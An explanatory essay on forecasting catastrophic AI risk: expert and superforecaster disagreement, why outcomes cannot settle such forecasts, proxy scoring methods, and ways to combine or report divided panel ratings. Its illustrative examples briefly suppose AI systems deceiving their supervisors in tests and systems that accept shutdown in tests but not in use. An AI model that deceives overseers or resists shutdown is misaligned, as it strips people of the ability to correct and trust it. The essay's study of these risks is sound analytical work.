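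Comparing professions on this panel reveals little. Experts, superforecasters and the public gave broadly similar answers about the Millennium Prize problems, while the experts differed widely among themselves. A quarter of the experts put the chance that AI would help solve one by 2030 at 50% or more, and another quarter put it at 10% or less. The superforecasters have since raised their estimates of AI's eventual impact by about twice as much as the experts have. In spring 2026 they expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years before the experts did, so the assumption that superforecasters expect slower progress is out of date.

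### From the speed of AI to its danger

It is tempting to conclude that the people who saw AI coming must also be right about where it leads. The institute itself wants to identify the most accurate forecasters on questions such as the programming test in order to see what they believe about other topics. For the risk of catastrophe, this needs an extra step. If we consider only two possible futures,

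P(catastrophe) = P(rapid) × P(catastrophe if rapid) + P(slow) × P(catastrophe if slow)

Evidence about the speed of AI bears directly on the chances of rapid and slow progress. It doesn't show how dangerous either would be.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert puts the chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 at 10% if progress is rapid up to 2030 and at 2% if it is slow. Catastrophe here means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. These forecasts allow a rough comparison between an expert who holds those views and a sceptic who thinks each conditional risk is 100 times smaller.

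| | Expert | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Risk if progress is rapid | 10% | 0.1% |
| Risk if progress is slow | 2% | 0.02% |
| Overall, with a 20% chance of rapid progress | 3.6% | 0.036% |
| Overall, with a 60% chance of rapid progress | 6.8% | 0.068% |

Both accept the same evidence that AI is advancing faster than they thought and nearly double their forecasts, but these are still a factor of 100 apart. Similarly, the two sides in the adversarial collaboration agreed that powerful AI would almost certainly arrive this century but disagreed about whether it would kill everyone.

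Still, there is some reason to apply forecasters' record on AI progress to their forecasts of risk. The median expert thought faster progress would increase the danger, though only by a factor of five, and optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that it leaves society less time to adapt. So someone who gave rapid progress too low a chance has probably underestimated the risk too, by their own reasoning.

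The misses may also reflect a fault in the method. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) describes how successful forecasters usually start from how often similar things happened in the past and adjust a little for the present. It suggests that this may work badly for AI, where reasoning from a big idea, such as the steady gains from training larger models, may have worked better. If superforecasters use the same method to reach a low estimate of extinction, the method's failure on AI benchmarks is a reason to trust that estimate less. It isn't a reason to accept the experts' estimate, because reasoning from big ideas has a poor record in most other fields. The article also reports the opposing view, that all questions about AI are so closely linked that the misses amount to a single unlucky result.

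A few outcomes are more relevant to catastrophe than a score at the Mathematical Olympiad. The AI Digest's survey asked in advance whether OpenAI would raise its own rating of the risk that its models help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons from "medium" to "high". The median forecast was 30%, and OpenAI raised the rating in 2025. Many forecasters had doubted that a model could give much help to people without expert knowledge. Yet three-quarters of the forecasters gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every human job would lead to an outcome as bad as extinction. They could be too optimistic about a particular danger while being more worried than most people about AI risk overall.

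The strongest reason not to judge forecasts of catastrophe by a forecaster's track record is that a catastrophe depends on steps that no resolved question has tested. An AI system would need harmful goals or a malicious user, its safeguards would have to fail, and people would have to respond too late. Being right about how quickly AI learns to program is no evidence of good judgement about governments. Even beliefs about how fast AI will progress are a poor guide to short-run accuracy. In the AI Digest's survey, people who expected AI to outperform humans at every task by 2030 forecast the 2025 benchmarks about as well as those who expected it later (p = 0.39).

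On balance, the record should make readers less confident in low forecasts of risk that rest mainly on AI advancing slowly. It should hardly affect their confidence in those that rest on the difficulty of killing everyone or on trust in human countermeasures. An organiser can tell which kind a sceptic holds by asking for separate forecasts under rapid and slow progress, as the panel did.

An organiser can also add questions about the intermediate steps, such as how long developers take to notice a system acting outside its instructions, or whether a safeguard that passed its tests fails in use. The tournament's next large set of questions resolves in 2030. One of them asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts gave it 9%. If it happens, the experts will again have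 been more accurate about the speed of AI progress, but the result won't test either group's views about what such a system would do.

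## Questions that no outcome can settle

The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030, and the results will show who better predicted the pace of AI progress. Most scenarios that an AI risk panel rates will never be checked this way, for various reasons.

| Why no outcome settles it | Example | What people will learn instead |
|---|---|---|
| It comes too late | Very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | Whether one has happened so far |
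| The condition never occurs | Catastrophe by 2030 if nobody takes further measures | What happened under the measures people took |
| Nobody is left to score it | Human extinction by 2100 | Only that it hasn't happened yet |
| The criterion is a value or a concept | How responsible regulators are for fraud | What regulators did and how well it worked |

Questions about what would happen under a policy need careful wording, because the policy may be a sign of how bad things already are. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a mask mandate during the COVID-19 pandemic. A government is more likely to impose one when many people are dying, so a forecaster might predict more deaths with a mandate than without, while believing that masks save lives. Similarly, governments might halt AI development only after a frightening incident, so an expert who thinks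 a halt would help could still consider a catastrophe more likely in futures with a halt. Karger and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by telling forecasters to assume that the government acts at once and that everything else stays the same. This makes the question clear, but the answer still can't be tested if the government doesn't act.

Forecasters who gave extinction a low chance can cite each year that passes without it as evidence, but if it happens, nobody will be left to credit those who gave it a high chance. The historical record has a similar gap. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued that we should expect to find few traces of recent disasters large enough to have prevented humans from existing, however common such disasters are.

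Waiting for outcomes wouldn't resolve disagreements about values and concepts. The severity scale in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the 2026 Delphi study, puts a global authoritarian lock-in on the same level as more than a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the lock-in might be closer in severity to more than 100 million deaths. No future event will show how many deaths a permanent dictatorship is equal to. A complete record of an AI system's behaviour also wouldn't show whether it had suffered, unless people first agreed on what would count as evidence of suffering.

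### Why the ratings can't show who is wrong

In the invented panel, loss of control gets an average rating of 4 from A, B and C and 2 from D, E and F. Suppose there is a true value, the rating that matches the real chance of the event, and that individual errors cancel out within each subgroup. Then

subgroup's average = true value + subgroup's shared error

The organiser knows the number on the left but neither of the numbers on the right.

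| True value | Shared error of A–C | Shared error of D–F | Difference between the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| 3 | +1 | −1 | 2 |
| 2 | +2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | +3 | +1 | 2 |

Every row fits the ratings. D, E and F might be too relaxed, A, B and C might be too worried, or all six might be too worried. Subtracting one subgroup's average from the other's cancels out the true value, so the organiser learns only that the two errors differ by 2.

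Collecting more ratings doesn't separate the true values from the error each subgroup shares. Two subgroups that rate 24 scenarios produce 48 averages, but the organiser has to find 24 true values and 48 shared errors. A third subgroup would add 24 averages and 24 more errors. Perfect agreement wouldn't help either. If all six experts had answered 4, the organiser would know that the two subgroups had the same error, but that error could be 0 or 3.

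An analyst who reports the panel's average of 3 as the best estimate assumes that the two errors are equal and opposite. That average also depends on whom the organiser invited. If three more experts who think like A, B and C had joined, the average would have been 3.33 on the same evidence about AI. Trusting the specialists, or the people with the best forecasting record, requires a different assumption about the errors. Any of these choices may be reasonable, but the ratings can't show which one is right.

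A question about responsibility may have no correct answer. If two subgroups agree about what regulators can do and what happens when they fail to act, but disagree about what regulators owe the public, it's not clear that either is wrong.

### How little quiet years teach

Each year without a catastrophe is weak evidence for the sceptics. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the concerned group's final forecast for an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The concerned group's forecast implies an 80% chance of getting through the 77 years from 2023. If the risk is the same every year, the chance of getting through the first ten is 0.8^(10/77), or 97.1%, on that forecast and 0.9988^(10/77), or 99.98%, on the sceptics'. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore give a likelihood ratio of 0.97 for the concerned group's forecast relative to the sceptics'.

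The last column of the table shows how a reader who began by thinking either group equally likely to be right should respond.

| Years without catastrophe | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the concerned group is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.97 | 49% |
| 77 | 0.80 | 44% |
| 800 | 0.10 | 9% |

After ten years without a catastrophe, the concerned group's forecast for the rest of the century should fall from 20% to about 18%. This drop would occur only because fewer years are left, so it would not be a concession to the sceptics. A catastrophe would multiply the odds in favour of the concerned group's view by 167, but there might be no survivors to update their forecasts.

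Constant risk is a simplification, and people who expect the danger to come soon make more testable claims. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade above 10%. If ten years passed without extinction, the odds that he is right, rather than a sceptic who puts the chance near zero, would be multiplied by about 0.9. In general, if an expert gives an event a probability of p and it doesn't happen, the odds on that expert's view are multiplied by at least 1 − p, so they can fall sharply only when p is close to 1. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of doom at 99.99%. That forecast would be very easy to refute if it had a deadline.

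People would learn more from years without a disaster if powerful AI had been in wide use throughout them, because that is when the concerned group expects most of the danger. They would also learn more if they counted near misses instead of only checking whether humanity had survived.

### When shared evidence produces agreement

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information* (1962) that shared evidence can bring people's forecasts into agreement. Their result applies to two people who observe the same unending series of events and update by Bayes' rule. If neither rules out anything that the other considers possible, their forecasts of the rest of the series will almost certainly converge.

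Suppose the series is a set of tests of a safeguard. Ana expects it to fail 2% of the time, and is as confident as if she had already seen one failure in 50 tests. Ben expects 40%, as if he had seen two failures in five. They then watch 1,000 tests, and the safeguard fails 100 of them. Ana's estimate becomes 101/1,050, or 9.6%, and Ben's becomes 102/1,005, or 10.1%. Their estimates started 38 points apart and now differ by about half a point.

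The theorem sets no limit on how long agreement can take, and forecasters can't observe an existential catastrophe repeatedly. It also guarantees agreement only about the two people's future observations. In *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement under Bayesian Learning* (2016), Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz showed that people who are unsure how to interpret evidence can see an unlimited amount of it and still disagree about what produced it.

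For example, suppose Ana and Ben both start by giving a catastrophe a 10% chance, then watch a million tests and learn that AI systems deceive their supervisors in 30% of them. If they interpret that rate as differently as they interpreted the single deception experiment, Ben still moves to 40% and Ana to 2%. They now make identical forecasts for the next test, as Blackwell and Dubins' theorem implies, but remain 38 points apart on the catastrophe. Another million tests won't narrow this gap, because both already know the rate.

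Experts on AI risk have large doubts about what the evidence means. Acemoglu and colleagues found that even very small doubts of this kind can produce large and lasting disagreement, depending on their exact form.

Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, gave a similar account of the adversarial collaboration in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He attributed the stalemate to different long-term expectations and worldviews, and saw no evidence that 1,000 hours of work would have ended it. In the earlier tournament, people's estimates of different risks were correlated, perhaps because some people think the world is fragile and others think it is resilient. A mistaken belief of this kind could distort a subgroup's ratings of every scenario on the list, so comparing scenarios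 with one another wouldn't expose it.

### The dispute over using these probabilities

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments shouldn't base policy on forecasts like these. In their July 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology, they argue that a government that restricts what people may do, for example by stopping companies from releasing AI models openly, owes those people an explanation. They add that a probability doesn't provide one unless the forecaster can justify it.

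Narayanan and Kapoor describe three ways to estimate a probability. The first is to look at similar past events, as an insurer does with accidents involving similar drivers, but they think no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. The second is to use a model. Astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to large ones, and use physics to work out how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. AI risk depends on technological progress and politics, which nobody can model so well. The third is the forecaster's own judgement, which varies enormously from one forecaster to another. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less.

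A good track record might still be a reason to trust someone's judgement, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it can't reveal skill at forecasting very rare events. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of everything, and another who knows the same probabilities but never gives a forecast below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would get the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion for the Brier score.

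Those figures are far higher than a sensible comparison needs, because they assume that the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answer the same ones, much of the luck cancels out and roughly 100,000 questions are enough. If the organiser asks only about independent events with a true chance below 1%, roughly 1,000 are enough. But skill at those questions would have to carry over to forecasting AI catastrophes, and the tournament had only 38 resolved questions on all subjects. Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion therefore holds for a panel on AI risk.

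Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the forecasts are too high. Many people become AI researchers because they believe that AI will change the world, and people in AI safety may give a high estimate to show commitment to the cause. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that there are reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, but set these aside because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict AI.

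#### Replies to the essay

Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events. In their essay, they object to making policy with numbers that nobody can justify. The host of the Doom Debates podcast unfairly dismisses the essay as a misunderstanding of the basics of Bayesian thinking in the episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024).

A reader's comment under an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor is harder to answer. If nobody knows the risk, the reader argued, nobody can be confident that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary or, as Narayanan and Kapoor also claim, likely to increase the risk. The reader accepted their advice to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but asked whether those policies should also help if it is high. Doubt about forecasts can't settle where the burden of proof lies, because that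 is a question about liberty and safety.

An official who turns down the $1 billion safeguard against a $100 billion catastrophe is acting as if the chance of that catastrophe were below 1%, even if she never estimates it. Karger similarly says in his interview that policy debates already depend on unstated forecasts, and that stating them lets people see where they disagree. He also concedes that nobody knows how to elicit good forecasts of very unlikely events, and that experts and superforecasters may both be wrong.

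Another reader asked what such a probability assumes about how people will respond. Someone who expects developers to prevent a catastrophe will give it a low chance, and an official might then wrongly conclude that prevention is unnecessary. Forecasters can estimate the risk from an asteroid if nobody acts, but there is no such baseline for AI, because keeping a system under control is also part of making a product that works.

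Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, agrees that a single probability is a poor way to express ignorance, but suggests replacing it with better numbers. He imagines a die with three of its six sides visible. One has a star and two are blank. At least one side has a star, so the belief that a star will come up is 1/6. As many as four sides could have stars, so the plausibility is 4/6. Someone who goes by the visible sides alone might put the probability at 1/3.

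Applied to Ana and Ben, Lohn's approach splits each forecast into evidence for a catastrophe, evidence against it, and ignorance.

| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability, from the evidence alone | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.001 | 0.049 | 0.95 | 2% | 95.1% |
| Ben | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 40% | 97% |

If both experts know this little, they nearly agree that a catastrophe is plausible and that the evidence for it is weak, but their forecasts of 2% and 40% don't show this. Lohn's method can therefore clear up some disputes, but it still relies on the experts' judgement of how strong the evidence is. If they all misread the same experiment, the error will appear in all these numbers too.

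#### What the two sides have said since

Narayanan and Kapoor still list the 2024 essay as foundational in *At a glance*, the guide to their newsletter, but their later arguments depend less on doubts about probabilities. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, treats AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet, not as a separate and potentially superintelligent species. Their *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the same institute in May 2026, argues for making society more resilient instead of restricting what companies can release. Stephen Downes, who disagrees with them, quotes their objections that extraordinary interventions restrict people because of harms that haven't happened, limit the freedom of people who aren't directly responsible, and bypass normal government.

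In a 2026 Persuasion interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan calls existential threats a valid worry but expects AI's effects to take decades. That is also a long-range forecast, based on the assumption that earlier technologies are a good guide to AI.

People who are more worried still give numbers, sometimes with strong caveats. Axios reports that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton recently put the chance at 10% to 20% and told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty among people who work at AI labs. If so, it makes little sense to say that someone who answers 10% is five times as worried as someone who answers 2%.

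### Scoring forecasts without an outcome

#### Predicting another group's forecasts

In reciprocal scoring, the organiser divides forecasters with good records into two independent teams. Each forecaster earns more the closer their forecast is to the other team's median. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if all the forecasters expect the others to aim for accuracy, they should aim for it too.

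Other strategies can also win the prize. For example, if all the forecasters expect each other to answer that pandemics will kill nobody in the next century, answering zero wins. Karger and colleagues show that this can't last if everyone knows that at least one forecaster always works hard, and everyone expects hard work to lead to the same answer.

They tested the method in June 2021 on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices, for the end of that month. One group could win a prize for accuracy, another for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a third by lottery. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median scores were −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the matching group and −0.34 for the lottery group. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the accuracy group did slightly better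 than the matching group. For questions about the next few weeks, trying to match good forecasters therefore worked almost as well as trying to be accurate.

For a second study, in summer 2020, they recruited two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters to predict how 13 policies or combinations of policies would affect US deaths from COVID-19. Nobody could observe most of these effects, because the policies were hypothetical. The teams didn't communicate, yet their rankings of the policies for 2020 correlated at 0.83. Later research supported some of their judgments, such as that banning gatherings of more than 50 people would have a small effect, but gave less support to their ranking of the stay-at-home order as the most effective single policy.

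The forecasters also predicted total deaths without any new policy, which people could later compare with events. Their median for 2020 was 280,000, and the country reported just under 379,000. That result was close to their 75th percentile, so the miss wasn't extreme. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, and the country had reported nearly 317,000 by the end of September. The scoring rule doesn't penalize a forecaster for an error this large if the other team makes it too.

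The mathematics shows why. In Karger and colleagues' model, each forecaster's information equals the truth plus random noise. If everyone's information also contains the same error, the gap between a forecaster and the other team is

(truth + shared error + own noise) − (truth + shared error + other team's noise) = own noise − other team's noise

The shared error cancels out, as the true value did when the organiser of the invented panel subtracted one subgroup's average from the other's.

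If that organiser paid D to predict the median rating of A, B and C, D should write 4 for loss of control while still believing the right rating is 2. This would usefully test whether D understands the other side, but it wouldn't show which side is right. The forecasters in the 2020 study mostly reported what they believed, though seven of the 19 who completed a follow-up survey said they sometimes hadn't.

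The 2022 tournament also used reciprocal scoring for its long-range questions. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the method works when extra effort uncovers little new evidence. They also point out that entrants in another tournament can start from the medians published after the last one. The forecasts might then converge without anyone having learned anything about AI. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend the method in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* and argue that it would be worth using even if the gains were modest and limited to the next one to five years.

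#### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

Dražen Prelec proposed another method, the Bayesian truth serum, in 2004. Each expert gives an answer and predicts what share of the panel will give each possible answer. The main part of the score is

log(actual share / predicted share)

where the predicted share is a kind of average of everyone's predictions. Experts also earn points for predicting the shares accurately.

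Suppose 30% of a large panel considers loss of control likely, but panelists predicted, on average, that 20% would. With natural logarithms, a "likely" answer scores log(0.30/0.20), or 0.41, and an "unlikely" answer scores log(0.70/0.80), or −0.13. The method rewards honesty because people tend to take their own opinion as evidence of what others think, so they should expect others to underestimate how common that opinion is. According to Karger and colleagues, a 2017 study by Frank and colleagues found that the method made people more honest in online surveys.

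Because an honest answer can still be wrong, Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy adapted the idea in 2017 to look for correct answers. If you ask people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most say yes. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg say no, but predict that most people will say yes. "No" is therefore more common than the panel predicts, and it is correct. Over several sets of questions, choosing the answer that was more common than predicted produced about a fifth fewer errors than choosing the majority's answer.

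This method can correct a majority's mistake if a minority knows better. On an AI panel, however, the 30% who answered "likely" would get the same score whether they know something the others don't or share a bad theory whose popularity their colleagues underestimate. If all the experts make the same mistake and expect everyone else to agree, the actual and predicted shares are both 100%, the logarithm of their ratio is 0, and the method can't detect the mistake.

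#### Coherence and proxies

An organiser can also give more weight to experts whose answers obey the rules of probability. In two studies that Karvetski and colleagues published in 2013, this improved accuracy by up to 30% over a simple average. It probably helped because people who contradict themselves tend to be careless or to know less. But forecasts can still obey the rules of probability when every expert's figures for a catastrophe, and for each type of catastrophe, are ten times too high.

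Questions about the near future have outcomes, so they can expose an error that all the experts share about those questions. Using those outcomes to judge forecasts of a catastrophe requires an assumption that connects the two, and in the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with long-run estimates of risk. Suppose both subgroups believe that an AI system that accepts shutdown in tests will also accept it in use. If systems keep passing the tests, all six experts will lower their ratings of loss of control, and if the belief is wrong, the new ratings will be less accurate than the old ones.

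### What an organiser can still separate

The organiser can check for rating errors without knowing what will happen to the world. Ana can confirm that she gave a yearly chance, someone who typed 40 instead of 4 will recognise the slip, and the organiser can use arithmetic to find probabilities that contradict each other. Even if a whole subgroup misread the question, the organiser can discover this by asking them to explain it in their own words.

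Experts may also discover a shared error in their reading of the evidence. Suppose A, B and C all rely on one laboratory test, and another researcher finds that a software fault made harmless systems look deceptive. If the three accept this finding and lower their ratings from 4 to 3, the panel has corrected the error without waiting for a catastrophe. But the researcher had to examine the test to find the fault, because no analysis of the ratings could have revealed it.

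The same approach works for the factual parts of a question about responsibility. The organiser can ask separately what regulators can do, what happens when they don't act, and what they owe the public, and then look for evidence on the first two.

The organiser can't rule out an error that all the experts share. A, B and C may still answer 4 after rereading the question, correcting every inconsistency and defending their evidence against every objection that D, E and F could think of. They may be right, or all six experts may trust a test with a flaw that nobody has found.

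## Reporting and using the ratings of a divided panel

An official who reads the panel's results will probably still ask how likely the catastrophe is. The organiser can reply with an average of all the forecasts, an average that gives some experts more weight, or a separate figure for each subgroup, and the choice can change what the official does.

Suppose ten experts on a panel estimate the probability of a catastrophe within the next five years. Five think like Ana and say 2%, and five think like Ben and say 40%.

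### Two averages and a 10% rule

The ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, of these forecasts is 21%. A common alternative is the geometric mean of odds, which multiplies the odds of all n experts and takes the nth root:

average odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ)^(1/n)

If half the panel gives odds of 1:49 (a probability of 2%) and half gives 2:3 (40%), the geometric mean of the odds is the square root of 1/49 × 2/3, or 0.117. This is a probability of 10.4%, which no expert on the panel believes.

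*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the 2026 Delphi study, cites safety guidelines for US dams and says that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be "intolerable" under many risk-governance frameworks. In MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), Neil Thompson, who worked on the study, makes the same comparison with nuclear power and aviation. Suppose a regulator makes this a rule and acts whenever the panel's figure reaches 10%.

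| Experts at 40%, out of ten | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.6% | 3.9% | 2% |
| 3 | 13.4% | 5.5% | 2% |
| 4 | 17.2% | 7.6% | 2% |
| 5 | 21.0% | 10.4% | 21% |
| 6 | 24.8% | 14.2% | 40% |

If the regulator uses the arithmetic mean, three worried experts are enough to trigger the rule, but with either of the other figures it takes five. When three or four experts are worried, the regulator's decision depends on which formula it uses, and the experts may not know that formula.

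The arithmetic mean hardly changes if the low forecasts get even lower. If Ana's half had said 0.1%, the arithmetic mean would still be 20%, while the geometric mean of odds would fall to 2.5%. The geometric mean can be too sensitive to low forecasts, because a single forecast of 0% makes it 0%. Replacing the zero with a small number avoids this, but the result depends on the number chosen. If one of Ana's five had said 0%, replacing it with 0.1% would give an average of 7.9%, while 0.0001% would give 4.1%. Zeros are likely in surveys that ask experts to spread 100 points over several levels of harm.

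The geometric mean of odds does handle new evidence more consistently. If everyone accepts a finding with a likelihood ratio of 4, the geometric mean rises to 32% whether the analyst updates each expert's forecast before averaging or averages before updating. The arithmetic mean rises to 40% if the analyst updates first and 52% if the analyst averages first.

The Delphi study's count of 18 risks that reached 10% is based on the arithmetic mean. Saeri and colleagues report that their figures agree with forecasting platforms' figures to within an order of magnitude. This agreement is some reassurance about the general scale of the danger, but not about a rule set at 10%, because 21.5% and 2.2% fall on either side of that threshold and are also within an order of magnitude of each other.

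A stricter limit might remove the need to choose an average. Under a framework where a 10% risk is intolerable, a 9% risk may be intolerable too. MIT Sloan describes the risks as far above the usual thresholds, which implies those thresholds are well below 10%. If the limit were 1%, the estimates from both halves of the panel would exceed it.

### Whether to combine the experts at all

One reason to consult several experts is to obtain as much information as possible (Clemen and Winkler, 1999). Averaging their forecasts is the easiest way to use all of that information, and averages are often more accurate than individual forecasts, as they were in the 2022 tournament. An insurer setting a premium, or a ministry comparing AI with pandemics, may also need a single number.

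On the Brier score, the arithmetic mean even comes with a guarantee that holds whatever happens.

| | Ana's 2% | Ben's 40% | Average of their scores | Score of the 21% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 0.960 | 0.360 | 0.660 | 0.624 |
| No catastrophe | 0.000 | 0.160 | 0.080 | 0.044 |

Lower scores are better, so in both cases the mean forecast of 21% beats the average of the two experts' scores by 0.036, the variance of their forecasts. An official who can't tell which expert is right should therefore prefer the mean to picking one at random. But in either case, one of the two experts does better than the mean. The geometric mean of odds has the same kind of guarantee on the logarithmic score, so this kind of guarantee doesn't show which average to use.

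The objection to combining the ratings is that the experts may have different theories of how AI works, and nobody has proposed a theory that gives the combined figure of 21%. Ben's half might believe that more capable systems hide their plans better, which would make the chance about 40%, and Ana's half that they follow instructions better, which would make it about 2%.

In *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?*, Keith (1996) objected that the share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is correct. The way organisers choose panels strengthens this objection. In his slides *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, based partly on his *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, Morgan recommends choosing experts to cover all the major perspectives in a field, not to represent it statistically. An organiser who follows this advice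 might invite five experts from each school of thought even if one school has ten times as many members.

Morgan thinks showing the range of judgements is generally better than combining them. He is firmest about this for non-linear models, where doubling an input doesn't double the output. Suppose the experts' figures are for the chance that a safeguard fails, and in an analyst's model a catastrophe requires two such safeguards to fail independently. Ana's 2% then gives a 0.04% chance of catastrophe and Ben's 40% gives 16%, which average 8%. If the analyst instead averages the inputs first, to 21%, the model gives 4.4%.

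Other fields offer similar advice. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, a study of river rehabilitation, found large differences between experts' judgements and notes that these may reflect different schools of thought. It suggests that analysts may do best to keep such judgements separate and examine how each affects the assessment.

The objection is convincing for subgroups with rival theories, but much less so for experts within a subgroup. If three members of Ben's half say 35%, 40% and 45% for much the same reasons, reporting 40% for all of them loses little information. An organiser can therefore average the ratings within each subgroup and report the subgroups separately.

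If an official still needs one number for the whole panel, she has to decide how much she trusts each theory. With w as the chance that Ben's half is right,

probability = w × 40% + (1 − w) × 2%

This is an arithmetic mean with weights that the official has chosen openly, instead of weights that depend on who accepted the invitation. It reaches 10% when w is about 21%, so the regulator's rule depends on whether Ben's theory has at least about a one in five chance of being right, which people can debate using evidence. The official could base the weights on forecasters' accuracy on questions with known answers only if that accuracy carried over to catastrophes, and there's little evidence that it does.

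### Belief and plausibility

Lohn, a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes replacing a single probability with two numbers, belief and plausibility. As in his die example, belief counts only the evidence for an outcome, and plausibility is 1 minus the evidence against it. If there is no ignorance, both numbers equal the probability.

These numbers are useful for describing one expert. Combining several experts is harder, as Lohn shows with two who are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe. An analyst first has to decide what to do with the remaining 85% and 80%. If they are evidence against, the analyst multiplies the experts' figures in pairs:

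- Both point to catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03
- Both point to no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68
- They conflict: 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29

The combination rules treat the 0.29 of conflict differently. Dempster's rule drops it and scales up the rest, so the belief is 0.03/0.71, or 4.2%. Yager's rule counts it as ignorance, which leaves the belief at 3% and raises the plausibility to 32%. Both rules assume that the experts bring independent evidence. Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling for experts who read the same evidence differently. When there is no ignorance, this is the same as taking the geometric mean of odds.

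The table applies these rules to Lohn's experts and to Ana and Ben. The first number in each pair is the belief and the second is the plausibility.

| What the rest of each expert's 100% means | Rule | 15% and 20% | 2% and 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster's or Yager's | 32%, 100% | 41%, 100% |
| Evidence against | Dempster's | 4.2%, 4.2% | 1.3%, 1.3% |
| Evidence against | Yager's | 3%, 32% | 0.8%, 41% |
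| Evidence against | Logarithmic pooling | 17%, 17% | 10.4%, 10.4% |

The belief in Ana and Ben's catastrophe can range from 0.8% to 41%, depending on choices that neither of them made. This range is slightly wider than the disagreement the method was supposed to clarify.

Dempster's rule can give a result below every expert's figure because it effectively starts from even odds and treats each forecast as new evidence. If two experts both say 10%, the first forecast moves the odds from 1:1 to 1:9, and the second moves them to 1:81, or about 1.2%. That makes sense if the experts relied on different evidence, but if both relied on the same paper, the rule counts that paper twice.

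The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh found a stranger result with Dempster's rule. Suppose one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis, another is 99% sure of a concussion, and each gives a brain tumour the remaining 1%. The tumour is the only diagnosis both doctors consider possible, so Dempster's rule assigns it 100% of the belief. Yager's rule would assign nearly all of the belief to ignorance, which seems much more sensible. Lohn acknowledges that the rules can produce "strange and varied outcomes" and that none of them is always best.

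Lohn's practical advice doesn't depend on any of these rules. He suggests asking experts for a probability and also asking how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. An organiser can publish each expert's answers about the evidence without combining them. Lohn expects that large plausibility figures may motivate more aggressive policy, but anything that people know little about has a high plausibility, including the possibility that the policy will backfire.

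### Choosing what to do while the experts disagree

An official doesn't always need to know which forecasters are right. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, from the European Food Safety Authority, recommends a simple group judgement where that is enough to show that the uncertainty is too small to affect the decision, and a more formal method where the uncertainty might affect it. The official can likewise check whether the forecasters' disagreement is large enough to affect the decision.

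Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 billion and she has three options. She can do nothing, pay $0.5 billion for monitoring that halves the chance of the catastrophe, or pay $10 billion for a full safeguard that prevents it. The table shows the price of each option plus the expected damage, in billions of dollars.

| | At 2% (Ana) | At 10.4% | At 21% | At 40% (Ben) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.0 | 10.4 | 21.0 | 40.0 |
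| Monitoring | **1.5** | **5.7** | 11.0 | 20.5 |
| Full safeguard | 10.0 | 10.0 | **10.0** | **10.0** |

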